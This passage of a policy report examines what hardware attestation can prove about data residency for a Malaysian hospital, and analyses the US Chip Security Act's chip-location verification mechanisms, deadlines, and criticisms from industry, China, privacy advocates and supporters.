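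Lucid's *GDPR Compliance Guide* claims to verify the processing location through hardware attestation. Its sample configuration selects Google Cloud's "europe-west1" region, which is in Belgium, and turns on a setting to block cross-border transfers. A measurement of that configuration could show that the program loaded with the right settings, but not that the server was in Belgium. The customer would need Google's assurance or a separate measurement to confirm the server's location.

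Lucid could measure a server's location by timing replies from landmarks. *Architecture Overview* describes a monitoring program called a "sovereignty auditor", which returns a region and a confidence score (the United States and 0.95 in the example), but it does not explain how the program obtains either. If the program uses delays, the strength of the evidence depends on the quality of the landmarks and the margin between the permitted country and its neighbours. If it reads the cloud provider's region label, the trusted execution environment is signing the provider's own statement about itself. *ClaimsAuditors* describes the detected regions as observations about AI traffic, so they might not refer to the server's location.

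Lucid is more cautious in *Independent Attestation Verification*, which shows customers how to check the evidence directly with AMD, Intel and Nvidia instead of relying on Lucid's own verdict. It warns that attestation covers only a single moment, that customers still have to trust the registry of approved software, and that a valid report does not rule out hardware flaws.

Customers receive the result as an "AI Passport", a signed certificate. According to Lucid's *AI Passports*, a passport is valid for 30 days by default, and its main fields do not include a location. If an application sends requests to a model on another company's servers, such as OpenAI's, the passport is marked "partially verified" because that model runs outside the trusted execution environment. For a hospital that must keep its data in the country, this warning could matter more than the green badge on the rest of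 the system.

Issuing a passport to prove that the data stayed in Malaysia might send some of the data abroad. Lucid defines the passport as containing the model's inputs and outputs as well as the attestation evidence, and Lucid's hosted platform issues it. Before using such a product on patients' scans, the hospital would have to find out what each passport contains and which country the platform is in.

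### Copies, outputs, staff and courts

Even if the hospital's key service has good location evidence and releases the key only to approved machines in Johor, it cannot prove that no other copy of the scans exists. A clinic might have emailed them to a specialist in Singapore a week before the hospital encrypted them, or an old backup might be on a server there. The hospital could not detect these copies from any report from Johor. To rule them out, it would have to trace the scans back to the machines that produced them and check every system they had passed through.

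If the operator keeps a backup of the encrypted scans in Singapore, nobody there can read them without the key, so the risk to patients is small. But a rule against holding records abroad might still apply to the backup, so the hospital needs to ask a lawyer or the regulator.

Outputs are easier to control at first. The hospital can approve only programs that encrypt every result with the hospital's key, and a reviewer can check the code for other ways data could leave. Logs and crash reports need the same care, because an error message might include a patient's name or part of a scan. If the hospital trains a model on the scans, the weights may also retain information about patients. Once the hospital decrypts a result or a model, its staff can send it anywhere, and the attestation from Johor will still be valid.

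Trusted execution largely keeps the operator's foreign staff from reading the scans, but data can also leave the country through the hospital's own accounts. If a doctor logs in from a hotel in Bangkok, or an approved support company connects from India, the program sends readable data to an authorised user abroad. The server's location evidence does not change, because the server has not moved. The hospital can restrict logins by device and network address, but a colleague in Malaysia could still share a screen with someone abroad.

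Whether a foreign court can obtain the scans depends largely on who controls the keys. If the hospital runs the key service, an American cloud company could hand over the encrypted files under a US order but could not decrypt them. If the cloud company runs the key service, it may be able to release the key or add another program to the approved list. Attestation would then correctly show that an approved program had received the key, even though the hospital had never agreed to that program.

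The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) expects customers to consider foreign disclosure laws before they choose a provider. In its Danish example, the provider keeps all the data in the EU but is subject to a foreign law that could require it to disclose them. The customer must assess whether the provider can give sufficient guarantees. If the provider hands over data against the customer's instructions, the EDPB regards it as an independent controller, legally responsible for that use of the data. An attestation report can show which program is running when the report is made, but not how the provider will respond to a later court order.

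### When the customer can choose the operator

These systems suit data residency better than export control because the hospital can choose whom to trust. It can visit the data centre before signing, watch staff write the location tags, and hire an auditor to check again later. If the operator refuses, the hospital can go elsewhere. A regulator can also restrict sensitive data to operators it has approved. BIS can likewise refuse a licence or insist on inspections, but a smuggler either is the operator or works with it, and so can attack the hardware in private.

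Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* proposes combining two roots of trust, one from the chipmaker and one from the data-centre operator. Like Intel's ownership statements, the operator's signature would help the hospital more than it would help BIS, because the hospital has investigated the operator and could sue it.

Cheating is also less profitable than smuggling chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the operator earns about $1.4 million a year from the hospital's 80 chips. If it could save 10 percent by secretly running the work in another country, it would gain $140,000. If getting caught would cost it a year's revenue, cheating would pay only if the chance of detection were below 10 percent. Smugglers who make $10,000 on each of 1,000 chips gain $10 million, and the company they lose if caught may be a shell they planned to close anyway.

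However, a hospital might prefer a cheaper service abroad to following the residency rule. It could then approve a program that sends scans to Singapore, or accept a location tag that it knows is wrong. The regulator would face two companies working together, and a key service controlled by the hospital would offer little protection. The regulator could require an independent party to approve the software and check the location before the key service releases a key. It would also have leverage over the hospital that BIS lacks over a vanished shell company, because the hospital has buildings, patients and a licence in Malaysia.

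## What do US rules require sellers to verify, and what is disputed?

US export rules mostly require sellers to find out about their buyers before a sale. They do not generally require anyone to check where a chip is afterwards. The Chip Security Act would add that duty. As of 9 December 2026, it was close to passing Congress as part of the annual defence bill.

### The rules already in force

In November 2026 BIS began to require a licence for most exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The same rule contains section 744.24, which restricts remote access by Chinese companies. The licence requirement excludes companies headquartered in the United States, so an American cloud company could equip its own data centre in Johor with 1,000 H100s without this licence, but a Malaysian company buying the same chips for a data centre there would need one.

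To apply the exclusion, a seller has to verify where a company has its headquarters, which a chip cannot attest to. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, so it could require the Malaysian buyer to accept regular location checks without waiting for Congress. It could not impose that condition on the American company, because that company would have no licence.

BIS came closer to adopting location checks in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Framework included an authorisation that let approved data-centre operators receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, and the terms of that authorisation named delay-based verification. In May 2025, two days before most of the framework's requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. The older "validated end user" programme, with its inventory logs, remains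 in force.

### The Chip Security Act in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) is dated 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House version the same month. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's package of amendments would include it.

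House and Senate negotiators released their agreed text of the defence bill on 8 December (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported the next day that the House's final version included the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. Nvidia had led a successful campaign to remove a different chip measure from the previous year's bill, but this time lawmakers' anger over Huang's testimony about smuggling strengthened support for the package.

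Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Huizenga had offered a detailed version on 28 June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), but negotiators may have changed some of its provisions before December. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, one of the other two measures.

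### Four ways to comply

Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism has to allow "reliable verification" of whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other that Commerce adds. The definition lists four kinds:

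| Kind of mechanism | What it could mean in Johor | Does it need cryptography? |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic on-site audits or inventories | An auditor visits and counts the chips | No |
| Periodic attestations by a company | An American operator certifies that all 1,000 chips are accounted for | No |
| Ping-based verification through a trusted landmark server | A server in Singapore times the chips' replies | Yes, to show which chip replied |
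| Other mechanisms or combinations that Commerce accepts | An inspector visits and has a sample of chips sign a challenge | It depends on the method |

A seller could therefore comply without any cryptographic check if Commerce accepted either of the first two. Here, "attestation" means a statement by a company, not evidence signed by a chip.

Commerce, not the seller, would decide which mechanisms are acceptable, and it could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It might accept a yearly audit in Germany but require pings in Malaysia. It could also reject a simple count as unreliable because, in the Super Micro case, replica servers were allegedly built to pass one.

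Company attestations are mainly for American firms and their subsidiaries, though Commerce could accept them from other companies it considers reliable. An American firm would have to certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The text does not set this condition for other companies, so Commerce would have to decide what to require of them. An American headquarters alone is weak evidence of honesty, since Super Micro is a Californian company.

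Earlier versions emphasized technology more. The House bill as introduced (reproduced by congress.wiki) defined the mechanism in one sentence and did not mention audits. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), a July 2025 redraft, removed a requirement that chips be "outfitted with" a mechanism. The version published in August (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) required chips to be "secured by" a mechanism that "permits location verification". By March 2026 the aim had become to verify whether a chip had been diverted to a destination of concern, which an auditor can do without any change to the chip.

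The new aim also covers less than an export licence does. If someone moved the Johor chips to an unlicensed building in Indonesia, a check showing only that they were not in China could still satisfy the Act. The main requirement does not cover remote access either, although Commerce's preliminary study would have to consider illegally "accessed" chips. McGuire said the defence bill would separately require Commerce to license remote access.

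### Deadlines and discretion

The Act would take effect in stages. The table shows the June deadlines, with dates calculated as if the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026.

| Deadline | Date | What Commerce does |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 29 July 2027 | Reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | 27 September 2027 | Proposes regulations |
| One year | 31 December 2027 | Issues the final rule and requires a mechanism for exported chips |
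| Two years, then yearly for three years | End of 2028 to end of 2031 | Reports on whether to strengthen the mechanisms |
| Two years after finishing an assessment | End of 2030, for the first one | Last date to require stronger mechanisms, if it wants them |

Commerce would have only 95 days between the proposed and final rules to collect and consider comments and write the final version. If the Johor chips arrived before the final rule, the Act would not apply to them unless somebody later re-exported them or transferred them within Malaysia. It also would not apply to the chips already hidden in China.

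The final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. This duty would cover chips that fail to reply, as well as chips that someone has tampered with. Commerce would have to allow a reasonable time for verification or repairs. If it allowed too little time, BIS would receive many reports about chips that were only broken or offline. The June text does not specify who would have to report, but it requires Commerce to ask for public comments on that question when it proposes the regulations.

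Commerce may also, but need not, verify a chip's ownership and location, keep a record of every covered chip with its location and current end user, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing the chip. Such a record would effectively be a chip registry, but Commerce could enforce the Act without one, for example by collecting audit certificates from each seller.

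The Commerce Secretary could waive any of the requirements, but only after concluding that they unduly burden US competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security. The Secretary would also have to find that existing export-control powers had not adequately addressed competition from foreign chips, and send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days in advance.

### Is it feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, gave to MIT Technology Review in November. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions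 that the company could of course implement the measures, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill. But other evidence also suggests that basic location checks are feasible. An H100 prototype has worked with rented servers, Nvidia has confirmed that its monitoring software can estimate a chip's location, and CSET considered a location-checking programme feasible at some cost. On-site audits are an established practice, so the industry's objection cannot apply to every mechanism on the list.

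The association has a better case for "untested", since nobody has published a trial in which skilled opponents tried to fool delay-based checks on thousands of AI chips. Foster and the association may mean different things by "feasible". Nvidia could probably release firmware that signs replies to a landmark, but the replies could still be of little use against an owner who had extracted a key. The Act would require techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law, which limits what Commerce can demand but could give companies grounds to resist anything newer.

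### Would it create a back door?

In *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that the same chips are also sold in the United States and allied countries. An attacker who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism might learn the location of chips in military systems or critical infrastructure, or even use the mechanism to disable them. The Center pointed to a clause in the Senate bill that would have required officials to study ways to "modify the functionality" of chips.

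The June text partly addresses the second objection. It does not list changes to a chip's functions among the methods to study, and it provides that nothing in the section directs the Secretary of Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area), or anything that meaningfully undermines cybersecurity. This is weaker than a ban, because it leaves Commerce's other export-control powers unchanged.

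The objection about location data is harder to dismiss. The June text exempts chips in the United States from the requirements, but Nvidia might still put the same firmware on all its chips because one version is cheaper to maintain. A flaw would then affect American owners too. How much danger this creates depends on the design. Software that only passes a landmark's challenge to the GPU's existing attestation system adds little new code and does not need to control the GPU's work. A mechanism that could also install updates or stop jobs would be a much more valuable target for attackers. Audits avoid both problems, although the auditor's list of chips and addresses would need protection.

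The Act also would not require location checks that need physical hardware changes. This avoids redesigning chips, but it leaves out enclosures that would make key extraction harder and off-switches that would stop a smuggled chip. Commerce's later studies would have to estimate the cost of defeating the checks on a large scale.

### China and the H20

China raised the same fears about back doors on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said Washington would let it resume H20 sales. The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged back-door risks in the chip. In its notice, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. The notice gave no technical evidence that an H20 contained either technology.

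Nvidia denied it a few days later in a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber, who wrote that the company's GPUs had no kill switches or back doors and should not have any. He argued that a built-in remote control would help hackers, and distinguished it from software that a customer chooses to install, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature. Nvidia's monitoring software is also optional. A location check required by US law would not be optional in the same way, even if it could not switch anything off.

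Outsiders can't fully verify Nvidia's denial that its chips contain back doors. Attestation would not settle the matter, because it relies on Nvidia, the company China suspects. Chinese laboratories could examine a sample of chips and might find a back door, but could never prove that none existed. There is no public evidence of a back door, and Nvidia would risk its business worldwide if researchers discovered that it had lied.

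Beijing may also have had commercial motives, since it wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. It was still objecting in July 2026, when it denounced the three chip measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

### Who would see the data?

A system that finds smuggled chips also collects information about honest owners. If Commerce kept the full record that the June text allows, it would have a list of advanced AI chips abroad, with the location and current end user of each. Malaysia's government might object to a foreign agency knowing where its ministries run their software, even if the agency never saw the ministries' data.

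Supporters can reply that a ping reveals only a chip's rough location, not the customer or the program. An independent organisation could keep the individual readings and report only the failures to BIS. This arrangement works for the location check but not for the record of end users, which is useful to investigators because it names those users.

The June text would require Commerce, when it proposes its regulations, to explain how they apply in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws, and to be flexible if those laws demand it. In Johor, that might mean keeping the detailed readings in Malaysia. But storing data locally would not help if a country forbade its data centres to tell a foreign government who their customers were. Commerce would then have to accept less information or stop the sale.

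### Would American companies lose sales?

Foreign buyers who dislike monitoring might choose other suppliers. To address this risk, the June text requires a yearly assessment of foreign chips in addition to the waiver. The direct cost of the checks should not drive many buyers away. A landmark would cost $25 a year for each Johor chip, or about 0.1 percent of the chip's price. Distrust could matter much more, particularly now that Beijing has told its companies that American chips may contain back doors.

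Buyers would also need a good alternative to switch to. FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for the bill, quotes McGuire's estimate that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be about seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If that is right, few buyers outside China would give up Nvidia's chips to avoid a ping. But the estimate comes from an advocate of stricter controls, and it compares single chips. A buyer with cheap electricity might make up part of the difference by using more Huawei chips.

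The Act might increase some sales. Its supporters have argued since the first version that better security would let the US government approve larger and faster shipments to partner countries. Under the June text, Commerce would be asked to recommend such changes but not required to make them, so companies would have to comply whether or not exports became easier.

Some of the lost sales would be ones the law is meant to prevent. Epoch AI estimates that 466,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025, which would have cost roughly $12 billion at about $25,000 each. Demand was so high that Nvidia might have sold many of those chips to other customers instead, but it has less reason than BIS to want every doubtful buyer turned away.

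Companies on the other side have interests too. GeoComply sells location checks and became known for verifying that online gamblers are in places where betting is legal. A federal mandate would create a large new market for firms like it. These firms have relevant expertise, but they are not neutral judges of how well the checks work. Independent tests would be more useful, especially if the testers tried to defeat the system.

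### Is it too weak and too slow?

Other critics support the Act's aims but think it asks for too little. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, compares the March 2026 version with the original. The June text allows a further comparison:

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring a mechanism | 180 days | One year | One year |
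| Reports of failed checks | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Optional |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Adopting the stronger mechanisms | Required if appropriate | Optional | Optional |

The change to reporting may be the most important. FDD Action argues that BIS cannot keep up with diversion unless companies have the technology to report it and are legally required to. Without a reporting duty, a seller could discover that 400 chips in Johor had stopped responding and perhaps wait for BIS to ask before disclosing it. Commerce could restore the duty in its final rule, but companies could argue against it first.

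Rehman also objects that the audits are only "periodic". If the Johor operator knew the date of each visit, it could borrow chips or bring some back before the auditor arrived. Commerce could fix this by writing short-notice visits into the rule, since periodic audits can still be randomly timed. Without that requirement, an operator would probably choose to schedule the visits in advance.

Commerce could act before the deadlines, as Rehman acknowledges. If it used the full year, the delay compared with the original bill would be about six months. At the average rate Epoch AI estimates for 2024 and 2025, smugglers would move about 118,000 chips to China in those six months. Location checks would catch only some of them, and checks under a hurried rule might catch fewer. But a year is long enough for a shell company to buy chips, ship them and close before the first check.

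Rehman wants the record of chip locations and end users to be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify an international treaty on AI. A compulsory record would also make it harder for BIS to overlook a missing chip, but it would require collecting more of the information that worries foreign governments and privacy advocates. The June text lets Commerce decide how much of that information to keep.
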